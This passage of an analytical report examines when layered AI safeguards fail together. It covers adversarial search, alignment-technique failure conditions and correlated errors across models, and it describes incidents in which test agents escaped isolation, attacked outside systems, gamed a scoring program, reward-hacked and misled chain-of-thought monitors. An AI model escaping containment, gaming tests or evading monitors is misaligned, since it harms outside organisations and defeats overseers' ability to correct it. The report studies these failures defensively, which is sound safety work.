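Dung and Mai compared the conditions under which each of seven alignment techniques could fail. A commenter in an online discussion of their paper objected that correlation between failure modes doesn't matter when there is an intelligent adversary, because the adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together.

The objection is correct about correlation in the usual sense. A correlation weights each condition by how often it arises, but an opponent has no reason to choose conditions in those proportions. Two safeguards that have never failed together in a million ordinary requests may still share a weakness on some input that no ordinary user would type.

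But an opponent does need conditions under which every safeguard fails. Under any given conditions, the chance that they all fail cannot exceed the chance that the most reliable of them fails:

J(x) ≤ the smallest individual failure rate under conditions x

If one safeguard fails at most 5% of the time under any conditions the opponent can create, the whole set fails at most 5% of the time on each attempt, whether or not the failures are independent. Shared weaknesses matter a great deal here because the opponent is looking for a condition that defeats every safeguard.

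Dung and Mai's analysis is more relevant to this question than the objection suggests. They ask whether a technique could fail under a given condition, not how often the condition arises. Two of their seven conditions also involve strategic behavior, with a system pretending to share its developers' goals during training in one and several AI systems colluding against the people overseeing them in the other. The analysis is much less informative about human attackers, because it covers techniques for building a safe system and sets aside monitoring and safety evaluations.

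The objection is strongest when an attacker can defeat the safeguards one at a time. Suppose an attacker tries random variations of a request against three independent safeguards, each of which lets 1% of them through. Getting past all three by luck takes a million tries on average. If the attacker can see which safeguard blocked the request and keep the parts that already work, it takes about 100 tries for each safeguard, or 300 in total. Adding two safeguards to the first therefore multiplies the number of tries needed by 10,000 in the first case and by three in the second.

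Layers regain much of their value if failed attempts are risky for the attacker. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that detection matters more than prevention because someone trying to get around a refusal has to succeed only once, whereas someone trying to avoid detection has to succeed on every query. Suppose that each failed try has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack. The attacker then has about an even chance of defeating one safeguard before being exposed, but only a one-in-eight chance of defeating three in a row. Without detection, a patient attacker would eventually defeat all three.

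### The case for placing catastrophe beyond the tests

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity. If the methods failed on a system strong enough to do so, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The methods must therefore work the first time, in conditions that differ from every test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

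This argument combines a shift with a chosen moment. Rising capability takes a system past the point at which it becomes able to win, and the system then decides whether to act. The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capability, because even a small step could cross that point. It also does not depend on extreme conditions being rare, since a system might remain in them permanently after crossing that point.

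Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, disagrees with much of this view. He expects AI to improve continuously but unevenly, with no distinct moment when artificial general intelligence arrives. He thinks future systems would largely be scaled-up versions of present ones, so developers could learn from present systems and test safety techniques on them.

Gradual gains in AI capability would protect training on AI feedback but would not help training on human feedback. Dung and Mai judge that training on human feedback breaks down once a system is far enough beyond human ability, however quickly it got there, because people can no longer tell good answers from bad. Training on feedback from another AI is vulnerable to a large jump in capability between generations, which would leave the AI evaluator much weaker than the system it is judging.

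Learning from small steps also takes time. Barak compares AI with aviation, which took about 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, while AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Barak concludes that safety will not take care of itself.

The disagreement depends largely on whether weaker systems would reveal what stronger ones would do. If misaligned systems make clumsy attempts before they can succeed, developers get warnings. The internal model that OpenAI paused in 2026 gave such a warning. But a system that understood its situation well enough to wait would give none, and its waiting would look the same as good behaviour. Gradual progress is therefore a fairly good answer to the risk of accidents but only a partial answer to Yudkowsky and Soares.

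### Stronger safeguards, fixed safeguards and weaker attackers

Safeguards that use AI may improve along with the systems they guard. If the thresholds in the load table rose as fast as the average load, the joint failure rate would stay at 0.064%. If they rose half as fast, the rate would reach 3.3% after three generations, compared with 32% if they did not rise at all. Barak argues more broadly that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. By this reasoning, a misaligned superintelligence is survivable if aligned ones command more resources.

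That argument seriously challenges any fixed capability threshold for catastrophe, but it relies on the defending systems being trustworthy. Their developers would have to establish this with the same alignment methods that had failed on the attacker. If AI systems could collude, adding more of them might strengthen the attacker. Extra intelligence also doesn't help a defender limited by something else, such as how quickly people install software updates.

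Other protections may depend little on capability. Dung and Mai put two techniques in this group. *Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity to suppress concepts such as dishonesty. *Iterated amplification* has a person break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results. By the inequality above, one protection that held at every level of capability would limit the joint failure rate of the whole set. But Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning rather than experiments, and a protection unaffected by high capability can still fail for other reasons. They expect representation engineering to fail if a model learns early in training to deceive, and they know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification, which requires a great deal of human work.

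Serious harm may also come from systems that are not at the extreme. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat it with Chrome. The Firefox attack needed no human input and could have exposed files on the computers of anyone who visited a malicious page, though that would not be a catastrophe.

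A downloadable model does not need to be highly capable for several safeguards to fail together. The original developer cannot monitor or shut down a copy that someone else runs privately. Running a private copy is a common shock that removes both safeguards at any level of capability. A developer who studied only the most capable systems would miss it.

Together, the replies show that catastrophe can happen outside the extreme regime, but not that the extreme regime is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is most convincing for a misaligned system that could prevent its own correction. It applies much less to people misusing AI, who can do serious damage with systems that developers can already test.

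### Which calculation fits which threat

For accidents with a single deployed model, it is right to treat high capability as a rare random draw. An analyst can estimate the safeguards' joint failure rate from the mix of demands placed on the model, and the tail dependence coefficient λ has its usual meaning. The estimate no longer holds once the developer replaces the model or gives it new tools or longer tasks.

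Deciding whether to release a more capable model requires an estimate of P(all fail | c), the probability that all safeguards fail, at the new model's capability c. If c is uncertain, the analyst can average over a range of forecasts, but all the model's demands share the same value of c. A forecast with a 10% chance of a large jump in capability therefore implies a 10% chance that the old test results are badly wrong for the whole life of the model.

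Assessing the risk from human attackers requires searching for the largest J(x), then estimating how many attempts they can make before someone stops them. Even rare attackers can dominate the total risk. In the opening example, if one demand in a thousand came from an attacker who could always produce the extreme regime, attackers would account for half of all joint failures.

Assessing the threat from a misaligned system requires the same search at the capability of the next model, but the system may also hide its intentions from its testers. The number of past joint failures is weak evidence about this threat, so the most useful figure is an upper limit on how often the most reliable safeguard would fail against a system trying to defeat it. A developer who cannot justify such a limit for at least one safeguard has no basis for a low estimate of joint failure, however many safeguards there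 are.

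## Which AI safeguards fail for the same reason as capability rises

One safeguard that holds at high capability can be enough, but several may fail for the same reason. The four main candidates are that people can no longer judge the system's work, that the system can tell when it is being tested, that AI-based safeguards are weaker than the system they monitor, and that the system gains abilities whose absence had kept it safe.

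### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study focused on which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. For each combination of seven techniques and seven conditions, they judged whether the condition creates a non-negligible chance that the technique fails to provide safety. They based these judgments on how each technique works and on other researchers' results.

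Four of the techniques are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, representation engineering and iterated amplification. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the stronger model will outperform the supervisor. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.

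*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Dangerous generalisation* means a system behaves well in training but not in new situations. In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Developers won't bear the cost | Extreme or sudden capability growth | Early deception | Collusion between AI systems | Emergent misalignment | Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Dangerous generalisation |
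|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
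| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Capability growth threatens four of the techniques but not two others, and its effect on Scientist AI is unclear. The four do not all fail under the same condition. Human feedback and debate fail when the system's ability is too far above the human judge's. Dung and Mai compare a person judging a debate between superintelligent systems to a gorilla judging a debate between people. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail when the step from one generation to the next is too large. A slow rise to superhuman ability might therefore defeat human feedback but leave AI feedback working, so the four techniques would not necessarily fail together.

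Representation engineering avoids the shared failure because it works on a model's internal activity. Iterated amplification avoids it because the person who breaks down the tasks controls which skills the system learns. Dung and Mai add that some tasks may eventually become too complex for a person to break down. Iterated amplification may therefore be safe partly because it limits capability, and that limit would not help against a more capable system that someone else built by another method.

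The paper's discussion is less favourable than the table in places. It concludes that capability growth is a failure mode for Scientist AI, because a very capable system might develop goals anyway or do harm without them. According to the discussion, systems trained by amplification may also deceive or collude, although the table lists neither as a failure mode for that technique.

Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Dangerous generalisation is the only single condition that defeats both. But if a system is extremely capable and also learned early to deceive, its capability could defeat debate and its deception could defeat representation engineering. In the table, iterated amplification is the only one of the seven techniques that neither condition defeats, but its cost makes developers unlikely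 to use it.

The table records judgements, not measured rates. A "yes" could mean a 2% or a 90% chance of failure, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from the table. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory.

### When people cannot judge the work

Several safeguards depend on human judgement. Raters score a model's answers during training, reviewers decide whether a monitor's alarm is real, and investigators read the records after an incident. If a model's work becomes too difficult for people to assess, training rewards answers that merely look right. The reviewers who should notice this are likely to make the same mistake as the raters.

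*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The company was creating reinforcement learning tasks, called environments, faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide about each environment that the automated checks flagged, and faulty ones got through. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its environments for various problems. In some cases, reviewers had dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

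Faulty training environments can teach a model *reward hacking*, earning the reward without doing the task as intended. To test the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Weak human review during training can therefore also make monitoring harder. However, Anthropic's reviewers seem to have lacked time rather than ability, and the company repaired the flagged environments before using them again.

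Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents provides more direct evidence of misjudgement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic relied on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, to conclude that they had mostly mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation.

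Anthropic then reran the models from chosen points in the records, changing the evidence they were given. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the models had discounted strong signs that the systems were real, and regretted making such firm claims based on what the models had written. The company also tested new automated monitors that read the chain of thought. They missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning, which had also misled people, led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated.

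These cases don't prove that human judgement must fail against more capable systems. Anthropic corrected its mistake within weeks, using a method that did not depend on the model's account. Dung and Mai also cite mathematical proofs that, under idealised assumptions, debate favours the truth even when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. They also cite experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which strong models outperformed the weak supervisors that trained them, though not on every task. The limits of human judgement matter less where a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof.

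### When the system recognises a test

A system that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in the two. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of its tests, the developer measures a failure rate of 5%. If a more capable successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of its tests, the measured rate falls tenfold, to 0.5%, although the successor is no safer in real use.

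Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards it needs and whether its safety training has worked. If the results are wrong because the model recognized the tests, every decision based on them is affected by the same error. The developer may then release a dangerous model with too few monitors or shutdown procedures, even though test recognition does not stop those safeguards from working.

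Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This possibility is hard to rule out because models do not always write down everything that influences them. After the incidents, Anthropic built a cybersecurity exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The company is therefore cautious about applying the results to real use.

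Test recognition could make results too pessimistic if a model attacks only when it thinks nothing is real. Such a model would look worse in a simulation than in ordinary use, unless it mistook ordinary use for a simulation. Recognising a test can also provoke bad behaviour. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents inferred how the test's scoring program worked and kept attacking outside systems to satisfy it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were wrong about the scoring and gained nothing.

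It is also unclear how far Mythos 5's behaviour depended on whether it thought the situation was real. When Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because it behaved badly both in tests and elsewhere, it is a poor example of a model that behaves well only in tests.

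Anthropic's pre-release tests also had a more ordinary fault, a gap in coverage. They had not revealed misalignment this severe, but they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since begun to fill the gap by adding tests, though this would help much less against a system that recognised every test as a test.

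### When the monitor is weaker than the system

Developers often use AI models to monitor other AI models. The monitor may be older or smaller than the model it watches, because it has to be cheap enough to run constantly and because the developer may not yet trust the newest model. AI feedback in training can also come from a weaker model than the one being trained. The reliability of both safeguards depends on the capability gap between the two models, rather than on the capability of either. A jump in the newer model's capability could widen that gap and make both safeguards unreliable at once.

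Anthropic tested several safeguards on the records of its three main incidents, after the fact.

| Safeguard | Result on the three main incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions in real time | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Classifiers (programs that detect and block prohibited requests) used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that check an agent's actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
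| New monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

A more capable monitor might also have accepted Mythos 5's reasoning, as Anthropic's investigators at first largely did, so the miss is not clear evidence that the monitor was too weak. What a monitor reads may matter more than how capable it is. A monitor that sees only actions can't be misled by a model's explanation of them, but it may lack the context to tell a legitimate action from an attack.

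OpenAI's results are the best evidence that monitors can keep up for now. OpenAI found that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI tested the monitors on past records after using its knowledge of the incident to improve them.

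The models were also easy to monitor because they wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated scoring. A monitor can be less capable than the system it watches if the system writes out its plans. But monitors, human investigators and safety tests then all depend on the chain of thought being honest and complete. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, which it tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. If models stopped revealing their plans, several safeguards would weaken at once, whether or not capability had risen.

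### When inability is the protection

Some systems are safe mainly because they cannot do serious harm, and this inability can hide the weakness of every other safeguard. Suppose a system is able to carry out a harmful act in only 1% of its attempts, and the other safeguards all fail in 20% of those cases. Harm then results from 0.2% of attempts. If the system's successor can always carry out the act, harm results from 20% of attempts, even though the other safeguards are no weaker than before.

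The clearest recent evidence comes from METR's review of Anthropic's case for the safety of its models as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

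The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that other measures would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The company acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

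Evidence that models lack dangerous capabilities is getting weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and that its best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to show what they still can't do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

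A system's inability to do harm protects people while it lasts, even if the system is misaligned, and developers can often measure it more directly than the system's intentions. Losing this protection does not make the other safeguards fail. METR's reviewers doubted that those safeguards could support the case for safety, but they did not find that all of them would fail together. However, a system that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly on it and look less capable than it is. Test recognition could therefore undermine both the evidence that a system is well behaved and the evidence that it is too weak to do harm.

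### The 2026 incidents in which agents left their tests

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, several protections failed or were missing on the same occasions. Both companies were running cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden information. OpenAI's agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, then found a fourth that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

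| Protection | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards used in public products | Off, to measure the models' full ability | Off, for the same reason |
| Isolation from the internet | In place, but the agents got past it | Missing because of a misconfiguration |
| Real-time monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests | Generally absent, with automated review of a sample of records afterwards |
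| The model's own training | Had rewarded some similar cheating | Included safety training, which did not prevent the attacks |

The top row results from one decision: to find out what a new model can do, a developer switches off the protections that would stop it. This resembles a common shock, except that it is linked to capability. Companies run these tests on their newest models, whose abilities they don't yet know, so the protections are off just when a model may be more capable than any before it.

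The immediate causes differ in the other rows, but both companies had treated isolation as a reason to do without other layers. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors for much of its internal work but had not extended them to these tests. When isolation failed, little else was in place to stop the agents. Counting each company's usual safeguards would have greatly overestimated how many were protecting these tests.

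The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. The institute found no escape from the test environment and no resulting harm.

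OpenAI's agents needed considerable skill to get past the isolation, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection and used basic techniques, so the Anthropic incidents required only moderate capability and an operational mistake. Even so, Anthropic thinks a human participant who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did would have realized that this was no longer just an exercise.

OpenAI calls its incident "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but its main ingredient, impossible tasks, was not. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, about 22%, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. A task that no model had solved was thus more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had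 solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI could have measured both task difficulty and persistence beforehand as sources of stress on the system.

The missing protections would probably have helped a lot. OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Fable 5 classifiers would have blocked the company's three main incidents. These results suggest that the companies had left the tests poorly covered, rather than that the agents were too capable for every safeguard.

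People also saw warning signs and did not act on them in time. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In late June, after another alert, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a further alert in July did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Detecting the behaviour better would not have helped if the company still lacked clear rules for responding to it.

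### Protections that may fail for other reasons

Physical limits are the safeguards least likely to weaken as capability rises. A computer with no network connection cannot reach the internet, however capable the model running on it. Someone has to connect it, or carry information in and out. Software isolation is less certain, because a more capable system can find flaws that its predecessors missed, as OpenAI's agents did.

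Limits on access lie somewhere between the two. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. The tests in its incidents ran on separate infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems or customer data. That separation held, but this is only weak evidence that it is strong, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to break into its systems.

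Protections run by other organisations can also have different weaknesses. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. PyPI's security systems did not depend on Anthropic's configuration or on the model's training. But the package had been available for about an hour, and 15 computers had already installed it.

Shutdown worked at OpenAI too, though slowly. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work on that family of models. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had since identified. No model had resisted. The delay came because OpenAI did not know everything that was running. Similarly, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. An oversight like this can leave a model unguarded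 even if the model is not highly capable.

These other causes may depend on capability. The more useful a model becomes, the stronger the reasons to connect it to the internet, give it permissions and let it work without supervision. A very capable system might also persuade someone to remove a restriction. Tighter limits take money and time, and in 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A physical limit can therefore fail at high capability because people choose to relax it. The developer can see and control that choice, unlike a flaw in a model's reasoning, for example by requiring several people to approve any new connection.

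## What measurements of AI models failing together show

The closest available evidence on joint failure comes from tests in which many AI models answer the same questions. These tests are relevant because many safeguards, such as monitors and AI feedback in training, use language models. If models from different companies are wrong on the same inputs, a developer who stacks three of them gets less protection than three independent layers would provide.

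These tests are only a proxy for how safeguards fail together. An opponent would look for inputs that fool every model, which exam writers don't try to do. The models in a test all have the same task, while a set of safeguards may combine a monitor with a disconnected network and a means of shutdown. Models also make far more mistakes on a hard exam than a developer would tolerate in a monitor. If two models each fail on 30% of questions, their joint failures come from roughly the hardest third of the exam, which is too large a share to count as a tail.

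### Questions that defeat every model

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. In June 2026 there were 17 problems that every model got wrong, or 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A Gaussian copula with one common factor predicted 2.1%, and a fuller version fitted to all 2,211 pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The underestimate grew with the number of models considered together, from zero for pairs, which the copula matches by construction, to about 2.5-fold for the whole pool. A common shock would produce this pattern, and Chen concluded that the models shared some blind spots.

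Chen withdrew that finding in September. All 17 cases were evaluation errors, Chen explains on the study's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026). In 16 of them, no response could match the form of the reference answer, such as "864 inches²", and in the other, a truncated answer was marked wrong. With the marking corrected, each problem is solved by at least one model, and the best single model scores 98.8% instead of 83.6%. The confidence interval did not account for marking errors, only for chance in sampling the problems.

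The audit changed Chen's other results in the same way.

| Test | Questions that defeated every model, June 2026 | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Harder competition mathematics | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
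| Mixed subjects, multiple choice | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124, judged ambiguous |

The science questions are weaker evidence than they first seemed that the format of a test can hide joint failures. After Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed together on some questions for the first time, perhaps because none could guess correctly any more. But most of those questions made no sense without their options. A screen for this problem left 54 questions, and at least one model answers each of them correctly when a panel of five AI judges decides by majority. If all five judges must accept an answer, every model fails on four of the 54.

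The models may still share blind spots. Finding no problems that every model missed among 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, and finding none among 54 is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. At least one correct answer is also unusually likely in a pool of 67 models. The best model alone missed about four of the 330 mathematics problems, so the others had to solve only those four between them. A developer with two or three similar monitors has far fewer chances for one to catch what the others miss.

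### How faulty marking imitates a common shock

A faulty answer key makes every model appear to fail, however able it is, which is statistically indistinguishable from a common shock. Chen was right that a single common event, not smooth tail dependence, produced the gap, but that event was an error in the marking. The proof that pairwise figures do not determine joint failure is still valid because it does not depend on data, and Chen's simulations of common shocks are also unaffected. However, the 2.5-fold ratio and the average correlations of 0.53 and 0.78 all come from the same June marking, so they are not valid evidence about AI models.

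Faulty questions are common enough to produce errors of this size. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are faulty. Repairing the test moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest in the rankings. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked apparent errors on physics tests and separated the models' mistakes from those of the marker and the question writer. Once the marking was corrected, models scored close to the maximum on leading tests.

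The distortion grows as models improve, so better models' failures can seem more closely linked even when their real mistakes are independent. For example, two such models might take a test whose answer key is wrong on 2% of questions. If each model gets 20% of the other questions wrong, the second appears to fail on 27% of the questions the first appears to fail, slightly above its overall apparent failure rate of 22%. If each gets only 2% of them wrong, that share rises to 51%, against an overall rate of 4%.

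Some shared errors turn out to be real when checked. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which four models unanimously gave an answer marked wrong. In one, all four set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, whereas careless slips would have produced different numbers. It is less clear that the models were wrong in another case, because they gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave it per gram.

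*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides firmer evidence, from questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its errors varied independently around their average. But these average errors had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging 15 models did not reduce the shared bias, whereas 15 unrelated biases would have shrunk almost fourfold. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%, so faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the shared error.

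### Pairs of models that make the same mistake

Larger studies have compared models two at a time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed two to seven percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

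Random choice among the wrong options is a weak baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Choosing the same wrong option also matters more for a vote than for a stack of safeguards, where harm occurs if every layer is wrong, even if their errors differ. When monitors can only allow or block an action, any that are wrong about it have made the same wrong choice.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy. Their measure, called CAPA, is

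κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. A value of zero means that the models are no more alike than chance. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the higher κ was.

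These similarities affect AI oversight. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. AI judges can therefore hide real joint failures and create false ones, and Chen's five AI judges could have made either error.

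Goel and colleagues also cite a finding about *unlearning*, a safeguard meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers had proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse, but it turned out to work in much the same way.

Tieman and Markou (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the other 36 models' wrong answers as the baseline for each pair, so two models did not count as similar just for choosing a popular wrong answer. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

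Tieman and Markou could partly predict which pairs of models would agree from the models' unrelated writing. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how many patterns each pair shared, after allowing for the characters used. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not predict agreement, which was about 0.14 for both the most and least similar pairs on that measure. A developer might use the compression method to choose monitors before observing any failures. However, the study is observational and covers only pairs, and even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

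### What adjusting for difficulty removes

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, appears to contradict these findings. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498, which suggests strong shared failure. Zinner then fitted a standard model from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The errors this equation left unexplained had a median correlation of −0.018 between models, so once an analyst knows how hard a question is, one model's failure adds almost no information about whether a typical second model fails. This correlation and CAPA are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly.

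*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports a similar result for the kinds of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used. Much of the apparent excess correlation disappears when the baseline accounts for the difficulty of each question, so the size of the excess depends on the analyst's choice of baseline.

The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that models fail alike more than their accuracies imply. Zinner found that, on average, almost none of this excess remains among questions of equal difficulty. Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains a different result, the rise in similarity with capability, and concluded that it does not. Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for differences in difficulty between questions, so shared difficulty may explain part of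 the excess they found too.

Models can still fail together even when question difficulty fully explains the overlap in their failures. For example, ten models might always be wrong on the same 1% of questions and always right on the rest. Difficulty would explain every failure, and adjusting for it would leave no correlation. All ten would still fail together on 1% of questions, whereas the product rule gives one in a hundred billion billion. Eckhardt and Lee's programs also failed independently on any given input but not over all inputs.

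Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a shared defect can also look like difficulty. Chen's questions with faulty answer keys, for example, would have looked hard. A near-zero correlation after this adjustment is therefore weakest as evidence about cases where everything fails.

The adjustment can guide the choice of remedy. If two monitors miss the same actions because those actions are hard for language models in general, the developer needs a safeguard that handles them easily, such as a fixed rule or a restriction on access. If the overlap is specific to the pair, using a less similar model may be enough.

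In a further test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small overlap of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093) that difficulty did not explain. The groups of models that failed alike had almost no relation to which companies made them. Zinner concludes that the number of companies does not show how many layers are independent, but not that the company is irrelevant. The broad result covers only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, because the rest had too few questions in common to compare.

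### How much protection a larger group adds

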